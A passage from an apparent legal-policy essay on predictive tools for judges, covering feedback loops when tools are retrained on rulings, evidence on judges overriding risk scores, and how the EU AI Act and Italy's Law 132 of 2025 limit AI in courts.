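of the change in the judges' views. At w = 0.8 that is 20 per cent after one round, 36 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three. It takes eleven rounds to pass 90 per cent. If the developer retrained the tool on all past rulings and not only the latest ones, the change would take even longer.

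A higher weight makes rulings more uniform and easier to foresee, but it also makes them slower to reflect changes in judges' views. At w = 0.8, 4 per cent of the original variance between judges remains. At w = 0.3, 49 per cent remains, but 91 per cent of a change in judges' views reaches their rulings within two rounds.

The evidence on overrides suggests that judges have given predictive tools little weight. When the tool's recommendation differed from her own view, the judge in Dane County followed it about one time in five. This is only a rough guide to the weight w, because she had to choose between two options and could not compromise. If judges gave outcome forecasts a weight of 0.2, 96 per cent of a change in their views would appear in their rulings within two rounds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and in Virginia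 the tool's influence fell over time.

That evidence comes from risk scores, however, and judges may respond differently to a forecast of other judges' decisions. A judge who has just met a defendant may think she knows better than his risk score, whereas a forecast of her colleagues' decisions suggests what a court of appeal might accept. Deviation alerts add pressure from her superiors. Evidence from American bail and sentencing courts therefore gives little support to the fear of self-fulfilling forecasts, but that fear remains plausible where judges face consequences for departing from the tool.

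Courts could avoid much of the delay by showing judges the tool only in even-numbered cases, as the Dane County trial did. Judges' decisions in odd-numbered cases would then reflect what they think without it. A developer who retrained the tool only on those cases would capture the whole change in judges' views after one round. In the next round, the tool would suggest 20 months and judges would impose 20. However, the tool would do nothing to reduce differences between judges for half of all defendants.

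### What European law allows

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 allows judges to use predictive tools but generally classes them as high-risk. The category covers systems that courts use to research facts and law or to apply the law to facts. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from judgments, and it does not cover a forecasting service merely because law firms use it to advise clients.

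The lawmakers' reasons, given in the Act's preamble, are that such tools can affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and may be biased, mistaken or hard to understand. Software may support a judge, but the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". The people who oversee a high-risk system must therefore understand its limits, know that users tend to rely on such systems too much, and be free to disregard its output. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This rule addresses only part of the feedback problem, because even a forecast that isn't biased against anyone can slow change in the law.

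The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025, exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The main duties for high-risk court systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments first proposed in November 2025 move that date to 2 December 2027.

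Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, sets its own limits on AI in the courts. When courts use AI, judges must still make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services and simplify judicial work, and it authorises tests of AI in the courts until the EU Act fully applies. The law rules out what Barberis calls substitutive predictive justice. It does not clearly forbid judges from reading a forecast before they decide, so auxiliary tools still seem possible.

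Both laws protect the judge's freedom to override a tool. This limits both the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts and how uniform a tool can make decisions. One judge in Milan may follow a forecast that her colleague ignores, and both will have acted lawfully. The EU Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. If courts recorded a tool's advice next to each ruling, researchers could find out how much weight judges give it and whether it makes their decisions more alike. France's ban on profiling judges would make such a study difficult there.
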